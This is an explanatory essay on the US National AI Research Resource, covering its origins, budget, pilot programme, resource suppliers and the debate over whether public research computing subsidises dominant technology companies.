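# The National AI Research Resource and the charge that public research computing subsidises Big Tech

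## What the National AI Research Resource is and who supplies it

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme that gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, leads it. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, and NSF is now making it permanent. The programme acts as a broker for resources that others supply. Universities and government laboratories provide some of them, on machines that federal agencies have paid for, and technology companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA provide others. Because of the companies' role, critics call the programme a subsidy to the firms whose dominance it was meant to offset.

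### Why academics lack compute

"Compute" means the chips, software and data centres that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they do. Most of that calculation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A researcher without enough GPUs can apply for time on a publicly funded supercomputer or use a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. The largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some researchers use cloud credits, which are allowances to use a company's computing or models. The company gives the credits away, or someone else buys them for the user.

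Training costs rise quickly with the size of the model. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the founding plan for the programme, cites published estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. By late 2024, no university in the world could build a frontier system to match industry's, according to a Stanford policy brief cited in Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. The brief raised the concern that research questions with no commercial payoff would go unasked. The task force also worried that the shortage was drawing talented researchers out of universities and into a small set of rich companies.

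### The push for a national research cloud

Much of the early pressure for a shared facility came from Stanford. According to Tech Brew, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), had by 2025 been pushing for a national research cloud for more than half a decade. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also recommended a national research resource.

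Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. The group started work in June 2021, and NSF says it drew equally on government, academia and private organisations. Its twelve members included Li; Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business; Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center; and Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego. Stanzione's and Norman's universities now run NAIRR's operations centre.

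### What the task force planned

The NAIRR Task Force's final report of January 2023 separates the coordination of NAIRR from the supply of its resources. One agency houses the programme (a majority of the task force chose NSF) and pays for an "Operating Entity", an independent organisation outside government. This body runs a web portal, allocates computing time, supports users and writes the rules that let different suppliers' systems work together. The resource providers, which can be universities, federal laboratories or companies, keep the machines. Federal agencies fund those providers, mostly through open competitions, and a steering committee of senior agency officials selects them. Industry also has a say in technical choices through a Technology Advisory Board, which the task force wanted to represent industry and government, "with some academic involvement".

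At full size, NAIRR was to have at least 18 resource providers. The agencies would make at least six awards every two years, each lasting up to six years, so three rounds of providers would operate at once. The task force capped each award at $200 million, with roughly $90 million for buying equipment and $110 million for operating it.

Most accounts put the total cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The report's budget table lists $2.25 billion for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. These add up to $2.65 billion, though the table gives the total as "~$2.6B". Resource providers would receive about 85 per cent.

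The $2.25 billion covers university machines, data, software and training as well as any commercial computing, and the report leaves the balance between them to the outcome of the competitions. The task force clearly expected some of the money to go to commercial computing, since it told the Operating Entity to negotiate "one or more public cloud contracts at discounted rates". (A "public cloud" is a commercial service open to any customer, not one the government owns.) Companies could also contribute resources in kind in return for access to NAIRR.

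The task force based its budget on past demand. It took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted for requests the machines couldn't serve, and arrived at about $53 million per thousand users, then allowed for growth. The initial target was to give 50,000 researchers, including students, 1,000 hours each on a four-GPU machine. NAIRR was to triple that capacity by about the end of its second year.

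### The pilot, from application to allocation

The task force wanted Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR first, but the programme began with a pilot, and Congress has not yet passed the authorising law. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave NSF 90 days to start the pilot (NSF, 2024). It opened the following January with ten other federal agencies and 25 non-governmental partners, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. Axios (2024) described it as a two-year project intended partly to increase competition in AI.

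Suppose a researcher at a small US college wants to train a model that detects disease in medical scans. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), a guide for applicants, she needs no federal grant, and for most of the resources she need not be a US citizen. But she and her team must work from an eligible organisation in the United States and make the results openly available.

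She can begin with a start-up allocation, which gives her up to three months on a single system after a short online form and a review of no more than two weeks. This lets her measure how much computing her training runs use. She then writes a full request of up to three pages, covering the scientific goal, the computing and storage she needs, the technical support she expects, and her team's experience. Reviewers want to see how she calculated the computing she needs. In Dahan's example of a request for teaching, 150 students who each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks come to 3,000 GPU hours, which the instructor then converts into the units the system uses.

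Review rounds run about once a month, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. They judge whether the project fits the pilot's themes, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the project needs NAIRR's resources. Selected proposals go to a matching committee, which pairs each with a resource and may cut the amount or suggest a different system. Our researcher hears the outcome within three months, spends one to three weeks setting up, and then has 12 months to use her allocation. In an early call, the NAIRR Pilot expected projects to finish in six months.

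Every resource provider, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. An applicant who asks only for government-funded machines can request that the non-government partners not see her proposal. An applicant who wants to audit a company's model through that company's contribution to NAIRR cannot make this request, because she has to ask for the company's resource by name.

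### Who supplies the resources

The list that Dahan presented in January 2026 divides the suppliers as follows.

| Kind of resource | Publicly funded | From companies and non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Delta and DeltaAI (Illinois), Vista, Frontera and Lonestar6 (Texas), Expanse (San Diego), Bridges-2 (Pittsburgh), Anvil (Purdue) | None listed |
| Cloud computing | Jetstream2 (Indiana), Chameleon | Microsoft Azure, IBM and partners, Voltage Park; on pause: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, NVIDIA DGX Cloud |
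| Specialised AI hardware | Neocortex (Pittsburgh), Voyager (San Diego), AI Testbed (Argonne National Laboratory) | Cerebras |
| Ready-made models and services that run them | None listed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq, SambaCloud |
| Software tools | None listed | Databricks, Hugging Face, Weights & Biases and others |

So researchers who want to train their own models can choose from many public machines, but those who want to work with a leading commercial model depend on what its maker contributes. Two of the three largest cloud providers were listed as paused at the time, with no reason given. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page says some resources may leave the pilot once everything the contributor offered has been allocated to projects.

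The public part of the pilot is smaller than the facility the task force planned and costed. The publicly funded systems for which Dahan gives GPU counts have about 3,500 GPUs in total, including some 1,360 NVIDIA H100s or closely related chips. Some of these systems also serve researchers outside NAIRR. The task force's opening target is equivalent to roughly 22,000 GPUs running continuously for a year. Chips have become much faster since 2023, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in GPU numbers.

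NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the operations centre, describes the resources that companies provide to the pilot as in-kind contributions. Public money still pays for some of the support researchers need to use them. *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch, 2024) reports an NSF grant for staff who help research groups use NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, one of the donated services. That grant pays a public university for technical support, whereas the task force's plan includes discounted contracts with cloud providers. Whether NAIRR subsidises the industry therefore has to be assessed separately for the pilot's donations and for the purchases that a fully funded NAIRR might make.

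### From pilot to permanent programme

In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's order requiring the pilot, but its AI Action Plan that July backed NAIRR and called for a lean, lasting organisation to run it. NSF opened a competition for an operations centre in September 2025. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but it continued while NSF chose a winner.

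Bruch (2026) announced in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* on 1 September 2026 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations centre, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will build a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate the resource providers and gradually take over functions that separate teams now perform for the pilot.

NSF's call for bids offered one award of up to $35 million in total over up to five years, and Bruch gives the same sum for the award itself. Tech Brew mistakenly reported in 2025 that NSF would spend that amount each year, for a total of $175 million. Spread over five years, $35 million averages $7 million a year, compared with the $60 million or so that the task force had set aside for its Operating Entity. The comparison is inexact because other grants still pay for parts of the pilot's operation,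 but the plans have shrunk considerably.

None of the $35 million pays for research computers. The terms bar the centre from buying or operating the hardware that researchers use, and from running the competitions that decide which resources get federal funding. Without the second rule, San Diego and Texas, which both supply machines to NAIRR, could end up judging their rivals' bids. NSF and the other agencies still make the decisions about paying providers, including commercial ones.

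NSF reported that by September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private-sector partners. Bruch's figure of about 900 is compatible with NSF's project count because it includes both research teams and educators. Demand has grown faster than the number of donors. A year earlier, NSF had counted just over 400 research teams and 28 private and non-profit partners, and the pilot had opened with 25 partners.

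In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to widen access to compute. The programme will support ten hubs at first and encourage them to connect with national AI resource centres, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). The NAIRR operations centre is to coordinate with the hubs. Because companies are among the partners, the question of who owns the machines arises again in each region.

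NAIRR still has no statute establishing it. The CREATE AI Act, which would provide one, first came before Congress in 2023. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. On 25 June 2026 the committee voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House, with an added amendment that requires NAIRR's resources to be interoperable, meaning that users should be able to run the same work on different suppliers' systems without rebuilding it.

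At the start of September, that committee vote was still the last action recorded in LegiScan's bill history, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Roll Call (2026) reports that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are drafting a broader AI bill that would also write NAIRR into law and override many state AI laws. That would tie a programme with unanimous support in committee to a much more contested question. The Office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, has said she hopes the House will take up the committee's bills before this Congress ends in January 2027. If the CREATE AI Act has not become law by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it a third time.

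## The critics' case: public money would strengthen the dominant companies

The most complete case against NAIRR dates from October 2021, before NAIRR existed. The task force had asked the public that year for advice on its plan, and the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) replied with a ten-page comment urging it not to build shared computing at all. Both organisations study the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. The signatories included Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who have since developed the argument further.

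The critics agreed with NAIRR's supporters that a few companies hold most of the compute, data and specialists, and that other researchers can rarely use these without going through those companies. But they argued that spending public money on NAIRR would strengthen the same companies.

1. Only the large technology companies can supply compute on the scale that NAIRR seeks. They also own the software and research environments that go with it, so nobody "meaningfully separate" from them could build an equivalent in the short or medium term.
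2. NAIRR must therefore license its infrastructure from these companies.
3. Public money then helps to expand their platforms, and researchers come to organise their work around them.
4. The companies become more central to national research, which makes them harder to restrain through regulation or public pressure.

The critics could quote NAIRR's own advocates in support of the first step of their argument. John Etchemendy, who co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI with Fei-Fei Li, had told the journal *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake", because it would be obsolete within a few years. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Whittaker said that only the largest companies could pay the hundreds of engineers who keep such infrastructure running. She pointed out that even the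 CIA rents its AI infrastructure from Amazon.

Still, "no plausible path" was too strong even then. Five days after the date on the comment, Etchemendy's institute released a blueprint that recommended investing in public machines as well as commercial cloud services, according to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021). Supporters writing in The Hill likewise wanted the government to buy cloud credits at first and build public computing for the long term. The critics were right about what the advocates wanted in the short term, but some advocates did have an alternative.

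Much also depends on what "scale" means. Universities can't match the companies' largest clusters, but the task force's eventual plan was mainly for shared time on small groups of GPUs, which university supercomputing centres already provide. The critics' point about software is stronger, because a university that owns its computers usually still fills them with NVIDIA's chips and runs NVIDIA's software.

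The two organisations wanted the money spent instead on expanding NSF's AI research institutes programme into neglected fields. NSF had recently committed $220 million to new institutes. The organisations counted law, anthropology and history as AI research, along with the work of community groups that document how AI affects people. The money would also pay for scholarships for underrepresented students, fellowships that place scholars of AI's social effects in federal agencies, and forums where the communities most harmed by AI could influence how it is designed and used. They asked NSF to stop letting companies co-fund its institutes.

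In the same comment, the critics also argued that large AI models discriminate against marginalised groups and consume a great deal of energy. They warned that NAIRR would open up government data before anyone had shown how to protect privacy, and that companies could later commercialise models that academics had built with it. They wanted the project paused until these problems were solved. Finally, they held that talk of a technological cold war with China served the companies' interests, because it made any restraint on them look like help for a rival. The objections about harm and privacy would apply equally to a NAIRR that ran entirely on public machines, so they are not evidence for or against the subsidy charge.

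### Three things that "subsidy" can mean

Whittaker put the charge most bluntly when she told FedScoop that NAIRR, unless fundamentally transformed, would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". Critics use "subsidy" for three different benefits: cash, future demand and political legitimacy. They tend not to distinguish between these, though each needs its own evidence.

In its ordinary sense, the subsidy charge means that the government pays companies for computing. The most detailed version is in *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, a 2024 chapter by Kak and Sarah Myers West in AI Now's collection *AI Nationalism(s)*. They describe the $2.25 billion in the task force's budget as earmarked for contracts with commercial cloud providers, capped at $200 million each. This misreads the plan, under which universities could compete for the same money. The task force also expected almost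 half of each award to be spent on equipment, which suits a supercomputing centre better than a cloud subscription. Companies could have won a share of the money, perhaps a large one, but the plan didn't reserve it for them.

The sums are also small by the industry's standards. Kak and West compare the full $2.6 billion cost of NAIRR with the $35 billion that Amazon had pledged for data centres in Virginia alone. They use the comparison to show that NAIRR could never compete with the companies, but it also suggests that the companies could never gain much from NAIRR. If cloud companies had won all of the $2.25 billion, they would have shared about $375 million a year.

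A company can gain future demand without receiving any public money, because researchers who learn on its tools may go on using them, as may their students and later employers. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's 2025 report, argues that the owners of cloud infrastructure profit from almost any growth in large-scale AI because developers have to rent computing. However, in a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), 85 per cent of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. Their use of a company's tools will bring it revenue only if grants begin to pay for cloud time or the researchers keep using those tools in industry jobs.

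Political legitimacy is the hardest of the three to measure. The idea is that a company gains standing when the government treats its platform as part of the nation's scientific equipment. In a later thread on social media, Whittaker argued that paying for academics' access would normalise the companies' infrastructure as "the way AI gets done". *Tech Giants Back National Research Cloud* (Curry, 2020) reported the companies' support before Congress had created the task force, and the 2021 comment mentions a senior Amazon executive who praised NAIRR while recommending Amazon's cloud for it. This support suggests that the companies expected to benefit, but they would have behaved in much the same way whether they hoped for contracts or goodwill.

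### The economics of chips and clouds

The 2021 comment asserts that compute is concentrated but says little about how the market works. *Computational Power and AI*, by Vipra and Myers West (AI Now, September 2023), gives more economic detail. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65 per cent of the cloud market in early 2023. NVIDIA dominated the design of AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the most advanced ones. Of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, between 325 and 1,400 could host an AI supercomputer.

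Vipra and Myers West also argue that the cloud owners have a reason to promote large models, whether or not a given problem calls for one. These companies have spent heavily on GPUs and data centres and need to keep them busy, which large models do better than small ones. The report connects this to what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it happens to suit the available machines. If that is right, the equipment NAIRR offers will influence which questions its users pursue. Public ownership wouldn't remove the effect, since a university supercomputer full of GPUs favours the same methods.

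The big cloud providers also give AI laboratories deep discounts to increase their own market share, and Oracle has offered start-ups credits worth several hundred thousand dollars. This is the critics' best evidence for the future-demand argument, but it concerns firms that expect to have money to spend later, which most university departments don't.

Vipra and Myers West base their warning about subsidies on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion to revive American semiconductor manufacturing. Projects announced after it passed included a $40 billion investment by TSMC in Arizona, but the chips made there would still go back to Taiwan for packaging. They conclude that a badly designed subsidy can deepen concentration, because the firms that already control a bottleneck are best placed to get the money. The lesson applies only partly to NAIRR, because the CHIPS Act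 was meant to pay manufacturers, while NAIRR is meant to equip researchers and can choose among suppliers.

The report devotes about one paragraph to NAIRR itself. It predicts that the shortage of compute would probably force the programme into a licensing contract with a large cloud provider, and it cites the 2021 comment for the criticism that NAIRR fails to "democratize" AI. The report is therefore strong evidence about the market but adds no independent evidence about the programme. Its one new, specific point is that the CREATE AI Act as introduced in 2023 did not require interoperability, so a researcher who built her project on one company's cloud might find it too costly to leave. The House committee's 2026 amendment would close this gap if the bill became law.

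According to the report, NVIDIA also worried about the power of the three big cloud companies, and steered scarce chips to smaller rivals such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. Microsoft ended up renting from CoreWeave. This complicates the prediction because NAIRR could buy commercial computing from companies other than the three leaders, although some of the money would still reach NVIDIA.

### From captured universities to industrial policy

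The weakest step in the 2021 comment's argument is the last, that dependence leads to weaker regulation. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), an essay published a few weeks later, explains how this might happen. Academics who need a company's data and compute have reason not to offend it. Over time they produce less research that is critical of the industry, and regulators and the public lose the evidence they would need to act. Whittaker cites the Cold War as a precedent, when the US military's influence over science shaped what scholars studied and dissenters suffered for speaking out. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the modern ties she describes, including industry-sponsored PhDs, company offices on campus and an NSF partnership with Amazon to define "fairness". She also accuses the companies of funding and promoting their weakest critics,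 in extracts that Antonio Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, sent to a mailing list.

A blog post on the essay, also called *The steep cost of capture* (2025), raises two objections. The first is that the company most people associate with AI is OpenAI, a newcomer, so the boom looks less like a plot by established monopolists. The second is that large models attract money because adding compute has worked. On the first point, AI Now's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. New companies can enter the market for models and still depend on established ones for infrastructure, which is what NAIRR would buy.

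The second objection is stronger. If scale produces better systems, academics have a scientific reason to want large amounts of compute, and funding other kinds of research instead would leave them unable to examine the most important models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) raises the same concern as Whittaker about researchers who depend on the firms they evaluate. But it treats the lack of compute as a cause of the problem, since a group without enough compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims.

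By early 2024 the pilot had opened, and Kak and Myers West took the argument to a wider audience in a *Foreign Policy* essay, "The Problem With Public-Private Partnerships in AI". Myers West repeated it that April in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). She said taxpayers' money under the full programme would probably flow to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and, further down the supply chain, to NVIDIA. She also questioned the aim of "democratizing" AI, saying it might only extend the technology to a slightly larger group of companies. She wanted the government to say first who would benefit.

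Kak and West point to CloudBank, an existing NSF project, as a model for what they fear. Researchers use its portal to access commercial clouds from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. A larger NAIRR could work the same way, and the CREATE AI Act, as they describe it, leaves the form of commercial access open. This argument is stronger than their account of the budget because it rests on something NSF already does.

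The chapter also softens the 2021 position a little, as its authors call licensing a pragmatic short-term route given how few alternatives exist. They also describe Empire AI, a university-led New York consortium with $275 million from the state and $125 million from private donors. It planned its own computing centre to avoid licensing a company's cloud, an approach the 2021 comment had ruled out at the national level. The authors consider such projects too small to change the market.

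Since then the critics have turned to larger subsidies. Brennan and colleagues accuse AI companies of using government subsidies and public contracts to reduce the risk of their investments, and argue that talk of "public-interest AI" helps to justify the spending. Their criticism there concerns public support for the industry as a whole. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) extends the subsidy charge to the tax system, calculating that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025, about 19 times the planned six-year cost of NAIRR. The press appearances that the AI Now Institute lists for August 2026 concern regulation and local resistance to data centres. Neither AI Now nor Data & Society appears to have published a new assessment of NAIRR since 2024, so their critique predates the operations centre and most of the pilot's projects.

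### If the companies donate

The 2021 argument assumes that companies sell to NAIRR. In the pilot they mostly donate, and the AI Now Institute itself refers to "donated resources". These donations are not a cash subsidy, because the donor bears the cost. But they may build future demand and legitimacy for the companies at least as well as sales would. A free trial is a common way to win customers, and a donor can present itself as a partner in public science.

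Donors can also attach conditions. Kak and West found that several companies' offers in the pilot let the company direct how researchers used them, for instance by limiting credits to certain types of institution or work. A company might offer its model for medical research but not for studies of the model's own failures. It would then influence what a public programme investigates without receiving any public money. Such influence is hard to call a subsidy, but it may be the more serious problem.

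It is less clear whether donations create lasting dependence, partly because the critics rarely say what they are comparing NAIRR with. Academics already depend on companies without it. As Whittaker points out, they either pay the retail price for computing or get a discount by tying themselves to a company through a job or a joint appointment. A researcher who gets her computing through a public broker that also offers government-funded machines may be less beholden to a company than a colleague who arranged a private gift. The critics show that NAIRR would leave researchers more dependent than they would be in a less concentrated industry, but not that it would leave them more dependent than they are now.

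### Whether the alternatives would reduce concentration

The spending that AI Now and Data & Society proposed in 2021 has a similar problem. Scholarships, fellowships and public forums don't create a new supplier of compute or make it cheaper to switch between existing ones. They could help indirectly, because experts placed in federal agencies might make regulators more capable, and scholars with no company funding can publish what they find. Such work can also be cheap. Biometric Update reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru started an independent AI research institute with $3.7 million from foundations, a year after Google fired her. But the proposals would leave the cloud market much the same. If NAIRR fails because it doesn't reduce concentration, these proposals fail too, although they at least don't pay the companies.

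AI Now's later work mostly proposes antitrust remedies. Vipra and Myers West propose separating cloud businesses from chip design and from the development of AI models, and either separating NVIDIA's chips from its software or requiring interoperability. They would also require providers to treat all customers equally and have regulators stop harmful mergers early, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it opposed NVIDIA's purchase of the chip designer Arm. The government could do all of this and still run NAIRR. Kak and West complain that antitrust agencies receive paltry funding by comparison, which is a good reason to fund them better but doesn't show that research computing holds them back.

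The critics can connect the two only if partnership with the government makes a company harder to regulate, as their legitimacy argument claims. There is little evidence that it does. By June 2025, as Brennan and colleagues themselves report, the Justice Department had proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising and was asking for a partial break-up. The pilot was then in its second year, and Google had joined it. Taking part did not protect Google, though a small pilot can't show how a $2.6 billion programme would affect the government's willingness to regulate.

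## The supporters' case, and the case for public ownership

Most people who reject AI Now's conclusion accept that a few companies control most of the compute, but they disagree about what the government should do. NAIRR's defenders want researchers to use the companies' resources alongside public ones. Advocates of public ownership distrust such partnerships, for many of the reasons AI Now gives, but they want the government to own more machines.

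### Research that only companies can afford

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li made the original case in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They argued that academics lacked compute and large datasets. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena, more than academic researchers could spend on one project. The presidents and provosts of 22 universities had agreed to sign a joint letter asking for a national research cloud. Etchemendy and Li expected the cloud to release a "pent-up supply of public-interest AI research", such as work on Medicare records that might improve health care and reduce its cost.

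Supporters expect NAIRR to make the big technology companies easier to restrain, while critics say it would make them harder to restrain. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that power will keep concentrating if only a handful of firms can do AI research, and that start-ups with little money will find it harder to challenge them. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, in The Hill, makes the same argument for a research cloud in its title.

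In FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud said academics had changed the debate about predictive policing by drawing attention to bias in the algorithms. That is good evidence for independent research but weaker evidence for NAIRR, since such work can often be done without much compute. Researchers do need substantial compute to train a large model or run one many times, for instance to check a company's published result. To examine a model that its maker keeps private, they also need access from the maker, which in NAIRR's case comes as a donation.

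Whittaker gave FedScoop the critics' reply to this argument, saying that the right move was to pause rapid AI development and first build democratic oversight centred on the people AI affects, such as those whose benefits depend on an automated decision. But if NAIRR were paused, the companies would go on releasing models while outside researchers waited for the means to study them.

### Machines that age

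Etchemendy objected that a government-built supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years. CircleID (2012) published the same objection before the AI boom, about publicly funded academic clouds, which need new equipment every few years. A researcher who rents from a cloud provider can move to newer chips without her university buying them.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked on government systems and in the AI industry, goes further in *government's role in AI*. He argues that government will never catch up because paying customers are more demanding than public researchers. Little happens if a scientific supercomputer arrives six to twelve months late, but companies make fortunes on lead times of months. He adds that politics influences where governments build data centres, while companies can build wherever they find space, power and cooling.

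Software is also part of the case for involving companies. An article in Red Hat Research Quarterly, a software company's magazine, says that the national laboratories already had supercomputers able to run AI models, but that open-source AI software had developed mainly on commercial clouds. NSF makes a milder version of the argument, saying that partnership with companies lets researchers benefit from "rapidly evolving AI capabilities".

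Supporters who make this argument accept the critics' premise that a national resource would need the companies' infrastructure. Critics at the AI Now Institute (2021) commented that it was unclear how NAIRR could avoid entrenching corporate control further, and newer chips don't address that concern.

Etchemendy himself reviewed Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), which proposed combining public machines with commercial services. According to Route Fifty, the commercial part was attractive in the short term because subsidies could get it running quickly. The objection that public machines age is strongest against a government that tries to match the companies' newest clusters. It matters much less to a student who can test a small model on a three-year-old GPU.

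### Several suppliers and a neutral operator

Google and IBM answered the critics in 2021. Google's Moore told FedScoop that none of the large AI companies thought one firm should be academia's only provider. He proposed a multi-cloud service like NSF's CloudBank and said this would help small companies as well. IBM recommended a "federated, hybrid cloud" linking systems with different owners, and continuing ethical review of the whole resource.

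If they are right, researchers don't have to organise their work around one company's platform. If a provider raised its prices, a researcher could move to another, and a university running the portal would have no commercial reason to stop her. NAIRR's current design follows much of this reasoning, with university centres coordinating the suppliers. NSF says the experience of the San Diego and Texas centres will provide the governance and accountability that a national resource needs.

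However, the critics were complaining about the dominance of a small group of companies, and being able to choose among those companies doesn't resolve the complaint. Kak and West cite CloudBank, Moore's model for avoiding capture, as their example of what they fear. Competition among Google, Amazon and Microsoft might lower the price NSF pays, but it wouldn't help a fourth company enter the market. Moore also had an interest in the outcome, since he sat on the task force that planned NAIRR while running a business that could sell to it.

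The House committee's amendment would require interoperability, which is easier to achieve for some resources than for others. A training job can move between two clouds that both rent out NVIDIA's GPUs, but a study of how OpenAI's models behave can't move to Anthropic's. The public machines in the same portal are probably the best protection against capture, because no cloud company can withdraw them. Judging by its work on the chip market, AI Now would presumably answer that NVIDIA profits from those machines too.

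### Lambert's qualified defence

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, wrote *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* for Interconnects after the November 2024 election. He had used credits from the pilot to run companies' models and called the amount "nowhere near a major amount of compute". He had not written about NAIRR before because it was "obviously imperfect" and he had hoped to see it mature. He thought its loss could set academic AI back by months or years, and he expected it to end by 1 January 2025 unless Congress or the new administration acted, but the pilot survived.

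Much of his case is about timing. University laboratories can't expand as quickly as companies, so the scientific study of AI is moving away from the systems that people use. NAIRR had spent a year slowly gathering chips, credits and data from companies and agencies. If the government abandoned this and started again in five years, it might be too late. He wanted the resources to help outsiders test closed models, to show policymakers how leading systems work, and to support open-source development and research that takes longer to produce results.

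Lambert also applies the subsidy charge to the idea of a national model trained by the government. He had heard estimates that the government could raise a few billion dollars for AI. If it spent that money training its own model, he argues, most would go to NVIDIA and the expertise would end up with a few people, whereas NAIRR would equip many groups. He therefore denies that public spending on compute must concentrate power, but he doesn't show that NAIRR could avoid buying from NVIDIA too.

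His biggest complaint was that placing NAIRR within NSF had largely excluded the Department of Energy, the agency with the most relevant experience of running very large computers. Argonne, one of the department's laboratories, does supply hardware to the pilot, so the complaint applies more to the programme's leadership than to its machines.

Lambert rejects the phrase "democratizing AI" too. Someone has to decide who gets scarce compute and tell other researchers that their work has lower priority, which he says is a strain even within Ai2. He wanted NAIRR to concentrate on language models and postpone large models for weather and the hard sciences until the public had some insight into the technology behind ChatGPT. The CREATE AI Act's full title, the "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act", expresses a much broader aim. A programme designed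 to fit this title literally will give many people a little compute each, roughly what Lambert received.

AI Now distrusts the same phrase but would probably dislike Lambert's remedy, though this too is an inference. Vipra and Myers West argued that cloud owners gain when large models dominate. If they are right, a national programme devoted to language models would push research in a direction that benefits those owners.

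### Owning the machines

In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, written for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) accept much of the critics' argument about buying from dominant firms. They add that a government which outsources its AI learns less about the technology, and so becomes worse at buying and regulating it. But they deny that a public programme has to license its infrastructure. The government can pay universities and non-profit institutes to run machines, as New York does with Empire AI, or it can create a "public option", a service that it funds and runs itself in competition with private ones. Japan's ABCI computing system is small by commercial standards, but companies and public researchers can use it.

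Sitaraman and Parek class the NAIRR pilot as "outsourced provision" because they say its resources are mainly private donations, though by their own count private firms supplied fewer than half of the types of resource on offer in November 2024 (16 of 36). *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, instead lists NAIRR under direct public provision, alongside the UK's university supercomputers for AI. Outsourced provision is a fair description of the pilot's commercial models, while its supercomputers fit better under direct public provision.

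*Computing Commons* shows that a critic of concentration can still favour public computing, as its co-author Jai Vipra had also co-written AI Now's 2023 report on compute. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US. The interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work. This weakens the critics' first premise, that only the largest companies can supply compute at the necessary scale.

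Davies and Vipra also accept part of Etchemendy's point, since hardware changes faster than governments usually buy it. Some people now think Britain made the "wrong bet" with ARCHER2, a national supercomputer built entirely without GPUs. Davies and Vipra don't think ownership is enough by itself, either. They propose independent boards to resist lobbying, some capacity reserved for testing smaller firms' hardware, and conditions that might require users to publish their findings and share the models they train. They suggest that regulators could make NVIDIA give fair access to CUDA, the software that ties many users to its chips. Sitaraman and Parek likewise warn that government computing projects could lock in the dominant chipmakers even while increasing competition among cloud providers.

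Vipra and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, wrote a brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20. They argue that the gap between academia and industry also exists between rich and poor countries and between companies and governments. They recommend an international agreement on open approaches to compute and on limits to the remote control of hardware. NAIRR serves only organisations in the United States, so it would not narrow the international gap, whoever owned its machines.

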